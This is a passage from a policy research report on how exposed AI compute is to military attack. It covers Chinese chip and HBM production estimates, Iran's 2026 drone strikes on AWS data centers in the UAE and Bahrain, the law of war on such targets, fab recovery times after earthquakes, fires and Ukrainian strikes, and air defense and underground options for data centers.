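Huawei accounts for nearly four-fifths of the Chinese-made compute in Zakaria's count, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller designers make up the rest. But many of Huawei's chips are only partly Chinese. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that about three million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations, reached Huawei from TSMC through a proxy, enough to match roughly a million H100s. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that TSMC has since stopped the shipments and notified the authorities, and that it maintains it followed the rules. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

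Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Export controls bar SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects this to keep it at 5- to 7-nanometer processes until at least the end of the decade. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Blablová and Rahman reported in July 2025 that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometer chips worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. The low yield is probably one reason Huawei gave its new Ascend 950 smaller dies than the 910C, since a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect.

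HBM currently limits Huawei's output more than anything else. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun making HBM. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. A smaller company, XMC, adds about a tenth as much in Epoch AI's model.

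Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Only 240,000 will have Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory that Chinese suppliers can provide, so they suit only some of the work of running a model. The remaining 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Together, the 2026 chips equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will ship. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would reach about one million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output by then.

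Estimates of Huawei's past production vary widely. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million dies that year, enough for about 750,000 910Cs at two dies each, but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of HBM. Epoch AI disagrees with SemiAnalysis about the total but also identifies memory as the limit.

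This limit should ease as CXMT expands. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, when the low performance of Huawei's chips will begin to limit the company more than the number it can make. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Chinese chip plants are a minor source of compute today but could become a major one within a few years.

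Counting in H100-equivalents also overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. On paper, a 910C equals about 76 percent of an H100, but according to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers measured 60 percent. The gap is wider in training because of software. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Losing foreign chips would set back Chinese training more than one would expect from the totals.

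### Shared plants and separate ones

About 1.9 million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in Zakaria's estimate, or two-thirds, are foreign chips that were bought, smuggled or rented. Nearly all of these came from the Taiwanese and Korean plants that supply American companies, and many of the Ascend chips in the remaining third contain parts from the same plants. A strike on those plants would therefore cut the supply of chips to both the American and Chinese programs.

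The American program would lose far more new compute than the Chinese program. China could keep making the roughly one million Ascend chips a year that use Chinese memory. At about half an H100 each, they add 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, less than 2 percent of what the United States already has. So the strike would freeze the American lead more than reverse it, at least until Chinese HBM production grows much larger. Outside AI, China could suffer more. Epoch AI traced chips through both economies, modeling a shock to Taiwan's production and a break in trade, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply disruption as the United States.

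China's own chip plants, like Horinger, are on the territory of a nuclear-armed state. China could damage the American program's chip supply by attacking American partners rather than American territory, but the United States could not stop SMIC or CXMT by force without bombing mainland China. In 2026, doing so would remove less than a million H100-equivalents a year from the Chinese program. Export controls already limit both companies at much lower risk, by denying SMIC the best lithography machines and restricting the tools that CXMT needs to make HBM.

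## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf, 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit a data center in the United Arab Emirates that belongs to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. By the next morning AWS had also lost a second site in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to Kahn's *Fortune* article *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any war. The sites ran ordinary cloud services for banks, apps and other businesses, and the attacks did not stop any frontier training program. Even so, they are the closest thing to a test of how long a data center stays shut after an air strike and who else the strike harms.

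### The attacks

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February. In *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, Markovic (2026) describes Iran's drone attacks as retaliation that extended to Gulf states hosting American bases.

AWS groups its data centers into regions. Its UAE and Bahrain regions each have three availability zones, separate sites that can take over if another fails. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, what AWS first called "objects" struck one of the UAE zones and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the backup generators, while they put it out. The other two zones kept working, and customers who ran their software in more than one zone stayed online. The next morning AWS reported trouble at a second UAE zone and at one in Bahrain within minutes of each other.

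The Stack, a technology news site, noted that AWS did not mention drones until nearly 36 hours after its first notice. AWS then said that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a facility in Bahrain.

The later attacks are harder to count. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again around March 23, according to LatestLY, an Indian news site, but Amazon did not confirm whether a drone had hit the site. AWS says it lost a second Bahrain zone in April, which took the whole region offline. The last reported strike was in early April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. At the end of April, Reuters asked Amazon whether drones had hit its facilities or landed nearby and got no immediate answer, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions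 damaged in Iran war*.

### From hours to months

AWS kept lengthening its estimate of the repair time. The table gives what AWS told customers on its public status page.

| Date of notice | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Recovery several hours away | (not yet affected) |
| March 2 | At least a day | At least a day |
| April 30 | Several months; region cannot reliably support applications | Several months; region unavailable |
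| September 15 | One zone's data and resources lost for good; work continues on the other two | Everything held only in this region lost for good |

AWS reported that the strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power delivery, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage in some places. Tom's Hardware also reported failed cooling systems. AWS's first notices described only a local power problem, and the company has not said how much each kind of damage contributed to the delay. A power cut alone would explain an outage of hours or days, so the months of delay probably reflect damage to the buildings and the equipment inside them.

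Engineers restored some services without any repairs by changing the software to work around the offline sites. By March 3, customers in the UAE could again use AWS's control panel and store and retrieve new files, but retrieving many of the files stored before the attack still depended on the damaged equipment.

In September AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and would report on progress "in the coming months". For Bahrain it promised only another update in early 2027. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026), an AFP story, describes several Bahrain sites and one in the UAE as impossible to restart. In mid-November, eight and a half months after the first strike, AWS's status page still listed both incidents as open. It marked more than 100 services in the UAE as disrupted, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI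 models, and SageMaker, which they use to train their own.

Eight and a half months is a poor measure of how fast a company can rebuild. The war made repairs dangerous, and at the end of April Tom's Hardware called the truce uneasy and warned that a chip shortage could delay replacement parts. Amazon also had less reason to hurry once most customers had left and it had stopped billing those who remained. An owner with a safe site and an urgent need for its compute might rebuild much faster. But an attacker that wanted to keep a site shut could strike it again, as the repeated disruption in Bahrain suggests.

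The move out of the Gulf is the most relevant part of the case for a frontier program. AWS began urging customers to transfer their work to other regions in the first days, and most did. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, an analysis for the research firm TeleGeography, explains that customers who had relied only on AWS's availability zones fared badly because the zones protect against a local fire or power cut, and the war disabled several at once. Copies in another part of the world survived. An attack on the scale of Iran's would likewise leave most of the American program's data centers running.

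A bank can run its software on a small number of servers, which almost any region has room for, but a developer that lost a cluster of several hundred thousand AI chips would need a similar number free somewhere else. Computing capacity is scarce, according to the head of an Amazon partner company quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), so the developer would probably have to take chips from other users. Permanent data loss did the most lasting harm to some Gulf customers, but it would matter less to an AI developer that keeps copies of its models elsewhere. AWS's notices don't include a count of the AI chips it lost, so the case provides no figure for lost compute.

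### Who lost service

Christian lists serious outages at three large Emirati banks: Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank. The payment companies Hubpay and Alaan also reported failures. Careem, a ride-hailing and food delivery app, went down, which disrupted daily life for millions of UAE residents.

Many government agencies, banks and health-care providers must by law keep their data inside national borders, so they could not move it abroad and had to wait while the local sites were down. They were probably also among the customers most exposed to the permanent losses AWS announced in September, which cover data held only in the affected places. Christian expects governments may have to change these laws to allow foreign backups.

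The failure also affected customers of other technology companies. MongoDB, which runs databases on AWS, told users after April 30 in a status notice, *Impaired Cluster Operations*, that they could not recover data held only in Bahrain. They could not move their databases out or restore them from backups there.

The harm that Amazon and these companies describe was lost service and lost data, and it fell almost entirely on people with no part in the war. MIRI's expectation of little collateral damage may hold for a remote campus that runs only AI, but it does not hold for a general cloud site. An attacker trying to stop OpenAI or Anthropic by striking a cloud company's buildings would first have to know which buildings also serve hospitals and banks.

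### Iran's reason

Haranas reports that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. According to Kahn, Iran's Fars News Agency wrote on Telegram that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain facility "to identify the role of these centers" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment on this.

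The claim has some basis. The American military runs part of its computing on AWS, including Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work. Several news organizations reported that the military used Claude during the strikes on Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. No public evidence shows that any of this ran in Bahrain or the UAE, and the public does not know whether the attacks interrupted military work. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the military did not disclose any effect and that Iran threatened other data centers across the region.

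Fars described the Bahrain site as a deliberate target, but it is the one that AWS said was damaged by a strike nearby. Iran may have aimed at the site and missed, or it may have later claimed a hit it had not planned, so the case is weak evidence of Iran's aims. Iran did not mention slowing anyone's AI development in any of its reported statements.

### Investors and the planned AI campuses

Before the war, the Gulf had become a major site of new AI construction outside the United States. Kahn reports that President Trump's tour of the region in May 2025 produced more than $2 trillion in investment pledges. The pledges included Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. Amazon had committed $5 billion to an AI hub in Saudi Arabia.

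Some observers in Washington took the strikes as proof that this had been a mistake and proposed moving AI work to safer countries. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, disagreed. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, published in May, Soliman argues that Iran tried and failed to make investors hesitate over the UAE's AI plans. Soliman published a second piece, *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, in July. Both came within five months of the first strike, which is early to judge projects that take years.

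Steve Witkoff, an American presidential envoy, told an investment summit in Miami that the Gulf now carries a "risk premium" because someone might blow up its data centers, according to MEPEI, a regional research institute. The strikes seem to have made Gulf data centers more expensive without stopping their construction. Amazon is replacing its UAE equipment and says it will stay in Bahrain for the long term. Epoch AI still expected the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus in December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the UAE was considering underground data centers.

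Amazon could absorb the loss of several sites. Haranas reports that the company planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026, and that AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter. Any of the other giant firms that supply compute to the leading AI developers could absorb a similar loss.

### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of war lets armies attack only military objectives. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines these as objects that contribute effectively to military action through their nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but governments and lawyers widely treat the core of this definition as customary law, which binds every state.

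The test applies to each object separately. Selling cloud services to an army does not make all of a company's buildings lawful targets, so the Revolutionary Guard's complaint about Amazon's support for the American military would not be enough. Iran would need to show that the sites it struck were doing significant military work or soon would be. The protocol also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target before they strike. If Fars was right that Iran struck a site to find out what role it played, Iran reversed that order. But a news agency's Telegram post is weak evidence of what Iran's commanders knew.

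If the army does use a data center, its civilian customers do not make it immune from attack. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, led the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. They concluded that computer infrastructure with both military and civilian uses is a military objective. The civilian uses still affect whether an attack is proportionate. The protocol forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This test depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, not on the outcome.

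Most of the harm in the Gulf counts for little under this rule. The manual includes foreseeable indirect harm in the weighing, so an attacker would have to consider deaths in a hospital that lost its records. It excludes inconvenience, and legally a bank customer who cannot make payments for a week has suffered little more than that.

Lawyers disagree about how to treat the lost data. Most of the manual's experts held that data is not an "object" because it is intangible, so erasing it does not by itself count as damage to a civilian object. Kubo Mačák, an international lawyer, argued in 2015 that the word now covers data. On Mačák's reading, an attacker who expects to wipe out a region's civilian records must count their loss as civilian harm in the proportionality calculation. Schmitt's reading is closer to the traditional meaning of the term, but it leaves much of what Bahrain's businesses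 lost out of that calculation, which is hard to reconcile with a rule meant to protect civilians.

Other scholars would tighten the rule. Henry Shue, a philosopher, and David Wippman, an international lawyer, argued in 2002 that an attack on a facility with both military and civilian uses should be much harder to justify when civilians cannot do without the facility. They were thinking of services such as electricity, before cloud computing existed in its present form, but their reasoning arguably extends to a payment system that a whole country relies on.

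For a frontier AI program, the first test would be the harder one to meet. A data center that trains models for an army, or runs them in its operations, could qualify through its use. One that only trains commercial models contributes nothing to military action today, so an attacker would have to rely on its purpose, meaning its intended future use, and argue that a more capable model would go to the armed forces. The United States reads the definition of a military objective more broadly than most states and includes objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as a major source of export income. That reading would make it easier for others to justify strikes on American AI companies, whose revenue supports the American economy.

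These rules govern how states fight once a war has begun. A state that wanted to strike a rival's data centers in peacetime would first need a legal right to use force. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defense against an armed attack or with authorization from the Security Council. Most lawyers who accept self-defense before an attack has happened limit it to imminent attacks, and a model still in training is hard to describe as one. Under MIRI's draft treaty, states would agree in advance to the use of force against violators, but the treaty could not bind a state that had never joined.

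## Chip plants stopped by earthquakes, fires and drones

Nobody has bombed a fab that makes leading-edge chips, so any estimate of how long one would stay shut after an attack relies on comparisons. Earthquakes, fires and a power cut have stopped modern fabs. Ukraine has attacked Russian chip plants, but those plants make chips of a kind that was new in the 1990s. The time companies take to build a new plant gives a rough idea of the delay if nothing survived.

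### Accidental stops

The table lists five stoppages at large chipmakers. The losses are the companies' own figures.

| Event | Plant's products | First restart | Normal output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, April 3, 2024 (TSMC) | Processors, including the most advanced | Within hours | 3 days | NT$3 billion ($92 million) after insurance |
| Taiwan earthquake, January 21, 2025 (TSMC) | Processors, including the most advanced | Not reported | A few days | NT$5.3 billion ($161 million) after insurance |
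| Fire at Wuxi, China, September 4, 2013 (SK Hynix) | Memory | 3 days, in part | 4½ to 5 months | Operating profit down 33 percent the next quarter |
| Fire at Naka, Japan, March 19, 2021 (Renesas) | Mainly chips for cars | 29 days | 97 days | About ¥17 billion ($155 million) in sales for each month of lost production |
| Power cut in Austin, Texas, February 2021 (Samsung) | Processors several generations old | Weeks | About 5 weeks after power returned | 300–400 billion won (up to about $360 million) |

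The two earthquakes hit the plants that matter most for AI. The first had a magnitude of 7.2. Chen and Lin, in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, report that more than 70 percent of TSMC's machines were working again within 10 hours, and more than 80 percent in its newest fabs. The buildings were sound, the most expensive machines were undamaged, and TSMC expected to make up most of the lost production. *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024), a news item from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, reports that all of TSMC's fabs were back to normal within three days.

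TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025) reports that the second earthquake was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, and that production recovered almost as fast. But the loss was about 77 percent larger. TSMC's *January 2025 Revenue Report and the Statement on the Impact of Earthquake* (2025) attributes the loss to wafers the company had to scrap after the main shock and aftershocks. A wafer spends roughly three months in a leading-edge fab, so scrapping one wastes up to three months of work. A fab can therefore run normally within days and still deliver fewer chips than planned for weeks.

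The loss from the January 2025 earthquake was about 0.6 percent of TSMC's revenue for the quarter. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* cites both earthquakes in warning investors that a prolonged stop in production could reduce its capacity and drive away important customers. Neither earthquake came close to causing a prolonged stop. Both hit plants that an attacker would target, but did far less damage than an attacker would want.

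The fire at Wuxi did much more damage, and it is the best precedent for an HBM plant. HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and Wuxi was one of two places where SK Hynix made DRAM at the time. The fire halted all production there. The next day, TrendForce predicted that SK Hynix would need at least half a year to rebuild the damaged clean room, the dust-free hall where chipmakers process wafers. It based this estimate on fires at two other chipmakers in the 1990s, according to Evertiq's *Fire accident in SK Hynix may lead to potential shortage* (2013).

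SK Hynix beat that forecast by a month or more. *China fire rattles world chip supply chain* (AFP, 2013) reports that partial production resumed after three days. *SK Hynix’s Wuxi Fab to Recover Fully from Fire Damage by Mid-January* (Kuo, 2013) describes a month-long halt, but this may refer only to the damaged part of the plant. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *SK Hynix's Wuxi fab to recover by mid January 2014*, the plant could process 30,000 wafers in October and 70,000 in November. The company aimed for 100,000 in December and expected to reach the normal 130,000 in January.

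From October to December, the plant lost about 190,000 wafers, or a month and a half of normal output. If it made almost nothing in September, the total rises to about 300,000 wafers, or 2.3 months. Counting all the time until full recovery as lost production would roughly double the loss, because the plant was making more chips every month. Counting only the three days between the fire and the first restart understates the loss, because nearly all of it came later.

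The SK Hynix fire cut world DRAM supply by 10 percent in one month, Kuo reports, and prices that analysts had expected to fall rose by nearly 20 percent. Customers therefore paid part of the cost. The company's net profit for the last quarter of 2013 fell 18 percent from the previous quarter but was still $729 million, according to *SK Hynix Q4 net profit hit by plant fire* (2014).

The fire at Renesas, a Japanese company and one of the main suppliers of chips for cars, happened during a worldwide chip shortage. The Japan Times (2021) reported in April that the company still expected to return to full shipments by early July, in line with its original estimate of about 100 days. The plant restarted on April 17, and Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) announced that production had returned to its pre-fire level on the evening of June 24. The fire affected only some of the production steps in one building.

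In February 2021, a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas power grid, and the local utility cut electricity to Samsung's fab in Austin. Power returned on February 20, but KVUE's *Samsung's Austin semiconductor back in action after February freeze* reports that production did not get close to normal until late March. The shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers. A Samsung executive quoted in ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million* said that the company had known of the cut in advance, had time to prepare, and recovered sooner than it expected. An attack might come without notice.

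Texas data centers came through the same storm much better, according to DCD's *Samsung Foundry Texas shutdown cost $360m*, an article in a data center trade magazine. A data center can usually resume work soon after power returns if its equipment is undamaged. This comparison covers only a short interruption, but the AWS sites in the Gulf, which drones physically damaged, were still out of service after eight and a half months.

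### Ukraine's strikes on Russian chip plants

The plant with the longest record of attacks is Kremniy El in Bryansk, about 100 kilometers from the Ukrainian border. It made parts for missiles, radars and air defense systems. Tsybulska (2026), in *Ukraine used Storm Shadow to strike Russia's most irreplaceable weapons factory*, counts at least seven attacks between 2022 and March 2026. Tsybulska, who runs a Ukrainian nonprofit, describes the plant as Russia's second-largest producer of microelectronics for the Defense Ministry. Its standard products used a 500-nanometer process, which leading companies were using in the mid-1990s.

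The Kremniy EL plant in Bryansk suspended production and evacuated 300 employees after a night of drone attacks in October 2024, according to UNN's *One of the largest military microelectronics plants in Russia suspends operations* (2024). Six drones struck it on January 24, 2025, and it stopped again, The Moscow Times (2025) reported. It must therefore have restarted within about three months of the October attack, though the second report does not give its output in between. RBC-Ukraine's *Drones strike Bryansk Kremniy EL plant again* (2025) reports another attack that April. Tsybulska concludes that no attack before 2026 did critical damage.

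The strike of March 10, 2026, was much heavier. Ukraine's General Staff claimed damage to the main production hall and storage buildings and expected production to stop for about six months, according to *Ukraine launches massed drone attacks on Russia. Day 1483 of the war* (2026), by the Polish government-funded think tank OSW. A week after the strike, OSW noted that no satellite images had yet confirmed the damage. Tsybulska cites later images showing several hits on the main building, and analysts at the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express who expected the plant to be out of action for years.

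Ukraine struck the plant again four months later, on July 7 (Zavadska, 2026, *Ukraine Strikes Russian Defense Plants, Crimea Rail Bridges, Belgorod Fuel Depot*). It may have believed that Russia had restarted part of the plant, or it may have wanted to prevent repairs. Either reason suggests that Ukraine did not consider one heavy strike enough to shut the plant permanently. There are no public figures for Kremniy El's output between the two strikes.

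Most claims about lost output come from one side in the war. The Ukrainian military has reason to make its strikes look effective, and Russian officials have reason to play them down. The stoppages of October 2024 and January 2025 are better established because the plant announced them. They lasted at most about three months and probably less, comparable to the recovery time at Renesas.

Attacks on two chip plants in Zelenograd, near Moscow, left even less evidence of lost output. On May 28, 2025, a drone damaged the roof and part of a building at Mikron, which runs the most advanced chipmaking process in regular production in Russia (90 nanometers), according to *The AFU Hit Russia's Largest Microelectronics Production Facility* (2025), a summary of Russian reporting by the Belarusian opposition site Charter97. An OSW analysis of the same day's attacks confirms damage to one building in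 the technology park where Mikron operates. Ten months later, Tsybulska expected Mikron to receive some of the orders that Kremniy El could no longer fill, so the plant was evidently still working.

The other Zelenograd plant, Angstrem, was among the targets in May 2025, but OSW found no evidence of a hit. Euromaidan Press' *Drones set Moscow Oblast fuel and military sites on fire* reported that a second attack, on May 17, 2026, had probably struck Angstrem. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Damage Main Workshop of Russian Angstrom Microelectronics Manufacturer* cites satellite images that show damage to the main workshop, which can process about 80,000 small wafers a year. A newer building for larger wafers appears undamaged, but the company was still trying to restore production there.

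Angstrem's accounts probably won't show what the attack cost. The company was already in bankruptcy proceedings, had debts from a failed 2008 fab project and planned to close unprofitable production lines, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse* (2026). A fall in output could come from those closures as easily as from the drones. Angstrem's 2025 revenue was about $56 million, roughly TSMC's revenue for every five hours in early 2025.

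Tsybulska writes that Russia can limit the effect of losing Kremniy El because it has stockpiles of components, Mikron can fill some of the gaps, and smugglers already bring in foreign chips. So Russian weapons factories go without Kremniy El's chips for less time than the plant is down. Tsybulska expects the shortage to grow gradually as the stockpiles run down.

Strikes on working factories also kill people. The regional governor reported six deaths and 42 injuries in Bryansk after the March strike, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Six killed and 42 injured in Ukrainian missile strike* (2026). Debris fell elsewhere in the city, so the figures do not show how many of the victims were at the plant, which employed more than 1,700 people. In June a strike on an electronics plant in Voronezh killed at least five, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Strikes Electronics Plant in Voronezh,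 Killing At Least 5* (2026). A data center needs far fewer staff than a fab, so a strike on a fab during working hours would probably kill more people.

The Russian cases resemble a deliberate attack on chip production more than any accident does, but the plants are very different from TSMC's. Some of their machines date from the Soviet era. Tsybulska notes that the companies that made them no longer exist, and sanctions bar Russia from ordering Western replacements. TSMC could order new machines, though it would have to wait for them. SMIC falls somewhere in between because of export controls.

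### Building a new plant

If an attack destroyed everything on a site, the owner would have to build and equip a new plant. The recent projects below show how long this takes and what it costs. The dates and amounts come from the companies, and several of the costs cover more than one building.

| Plant | Construction began | Production or next stage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: TSMC Fab 18, Taiwan | January 2018 | Production in the second quarter of 2020 | More than NT$500 billion (about $17 billion) for three phases |
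| Logic: TSMC's first Arizona fab | April 2021 | Production in late 2024 | $40 billion for the first two Arizona fabs |
| HBM: SK Hynix M15X, South Korea | April 2024 | Clean room opened October 2025; machines followed | More than 20 trillion won (about $15 billion) |
| Packaging: Amkor, Arizona | October 2025 | Production planned for early 2028 | $7 billion |

A leading-edge logic fab thus took a little over two years in Taiwan and about three and a half in Arizona. John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 654 days from the start of construction to production in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. These averages include many plants much simpler than today's leading-edge fabs.

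Fab costs have risen quickly. The four Arizona fabs that TSMC announced in July 2026 average about $25 billion each. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated that replacing all of Taiwan's contract chipmaking elsewhere would cost $350 billion and take at least three years. That amount would pay for only 14 fabs at the new Arizona price, so a current estimate would probably be higher.

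HBM plants are not much quicker to build. SK Hynix built M15X next to an existing fab and still needed 18 months before it could start moving machines in. Buying a finished building saves only some of this time. In January 2026 Micron agreed to buy an existing fab in Taiwan for $1.8 billion, but did not expect substantial memory output there until the second half of 2027.

Packaging plants cost less, and their owners can often add capacity faster than they could build a new plant. Amkor, an American packaging company, plans for more than two years between groundbreaking and production in Arizona. But TSMC recently expanded its CoWoS packaging partly by adding machines to buildings it already had. In 2024 it also bought a display factory from the Taiwanese company Innolux to convert for packaging, so it didn't have to construct a new building.

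New plants can take far longer to build under sanctions. Russia began building a fab for 28-nanometer chips in 2021. Militarnyi considers it unlikely to open before 2030 to 2035, 9 to 14 years after work began, because Russia cannot buy the lithography machines it needs and Chinese alternatives are still in testing. TSMC was already mass-producing 28-nanometer chips in 2011.

### Between an accident and a new plant

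Accidents probably understate how long an attack would stop a plant. The damage at Wuxi and Naka was confined to part of each plant, and the earthquakes in Taiwan left the fabs structurally sound. An attacker would try to do more damage and could strike again, as Ukraine did at Kremniy El. Repair crews might also be unwilling to work on a site that could be attacked again.

Owners recovering from accidents also had a lot of help. SK Hynix replaced some burned equipment with machines from another of its fabs and sent hundreds of experts to Wuxi. At Naka, as many as 1,600 people a day came from suppliers, equipment makers and construction companies, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021). After an attack on several plants at once, the owners would compete for the same specialists and machines, and they might have no undamaged fab to borrow equipment from.

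The time needed to build a new plant, on the other hand, probably overstates how long an attack would stop production. A company building on new land has to arrange permits, power and water, and hire a workforce. TSMC blamed a shortage of skilled workers when it postponed production in Arizona in 2023. After an attack in Taiwan, it would still have the land, its production methods and most of its engineers, unless the attack killed many of them. Customers would already have approved chips from the same process, and governments would be eager to speed up the work. An attack would also rarely destroy everything. At Angstrem, a second production building seems to have survived undamaged.

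It therefore seems plausible that a single badly damaged leading-edge fab would stop for between six months and two years. Six months is a little longer than the recovery at Wuxi took, and two years is a little less than it took to build Fab 18. This range is untested, and it would not hold if many fabs needed new machines at the same time.

The tightest limit in that case would be ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. ASML reported selling 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, at an average price of roughly €240 million in 2025. It has sold a little over 300 since 2017. TSMC said in 2024 that it owned 56 percent of the world's EUV machines, which would be about 170 today if its share has not changed. At the 2025 rate, ASML would need about three and a half years to replace them all, with none left for Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron or Intel. The wait might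 be shorter, because ASML is expanding and governments could ask other chipmakers to give up their places in the queue.

The limit on ASML's output of EUV machines would matter much less for the other chip plants. HBM makers use these machines for only a few steps, and packaging plants do not need them at all. SMIC has none, so the limit would not affect how fast China could rebuild.

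## Protecting data centers and chip plants from attack

A badly damaged chip plant could stay shut for a year or more, so its owner has a strong reason to protect it. But data centers are easier to protect, mainly because a company can spread one across many buildings. Both are hard to bury, and air defense is the only protection a government could add to either within months.

### Air defense for large campuses

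Companies designed data center security to keep out thieves and hackers. After Iran's strikes in March 2026, Amazon asked the governments of the UAE and Bahrain to strengthen their defenses, and other companies reportedly joined the request, according to Statement's *Middle East*, a news item based on CNBC's reporting. The Gulf monarchies did not classify data centers as strategic sites at the time. In the meantime, the companies relied on evacuating staff and moving customers' work elsewhere.

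Air defense is cheap compared with what it would protect. Enough H100 chips to match the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American site, would cost about $34 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. SpaceXAI probably paid less, because newer chips deliver more computing per dollar. An American Patriot battery costs roughly $1 billion with its missiles. Supply is a greater obstacle than cost. Buyers have waited years for new batteries, and a government that moves an existing one to a data center has to take it from a city or a military base.

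The size of the newest campuses helps the defender in one way, by concentrating computing capacity in fewer places. Fortune (2026) reports that a data center built before the AI boom might have covered 100,000 to 300,000 square feet in a single building, while the largest AI campuses can have millions of square feet on hundreds or thousands of acres. A government could plausibly guard five such campuses, but not the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. The largest American campuses are also farther from hostile countries than the Gulf sites, which were within range of Iranian drones.

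No air defense stops every attack. On March 21, Iran hit two towns near Israel's main nuclear research center, shattering buildings and seriously injuring at least seven people, Magdy, Lidman and Lawless (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Israel has one of the densest missile defense networks in the world and had strong reason to protect the area, though one night's strikes don't show what share of missiles got through. A data center can also lose service without a direct hit. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, attributes the damage at Amazon's Bahrain site to debris from a nearby strike.

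### Data centers underground

Underground data centers already exist, but *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes them as an expensive niche solution. TeckNexus' *Underground AI Data Centers* lists several, including a nuclear-era British bunker, the Pionen bunker in Stockholm and a mountain vault in Svalbard. Their operators mostly store archives or run ordinary cloud services.

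Most underground data centers are tiny by the standards of AI. Pionen has about 1,200 square meters of floor space. One of the largest is in a former mine at Lefdal in Norway, whose operator advertises room for up to 120,000 square meters and 200 megawatts. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 200 megawatts would run about 230,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a fifth of what Colossus 2 contains. So far the mine's best-known AI tenant is Norway's national supercomputer, Olivia, which has about 300 AI chips.

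A developer that wanted more protection would have to build underground. An ordinary large campus takes almost two years to build, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long, so one begun today would open between 2032 and 2036. In the meantime, the developer would have to keep adding capacity elsewhere or fall behind rivals that kept building on the surface.

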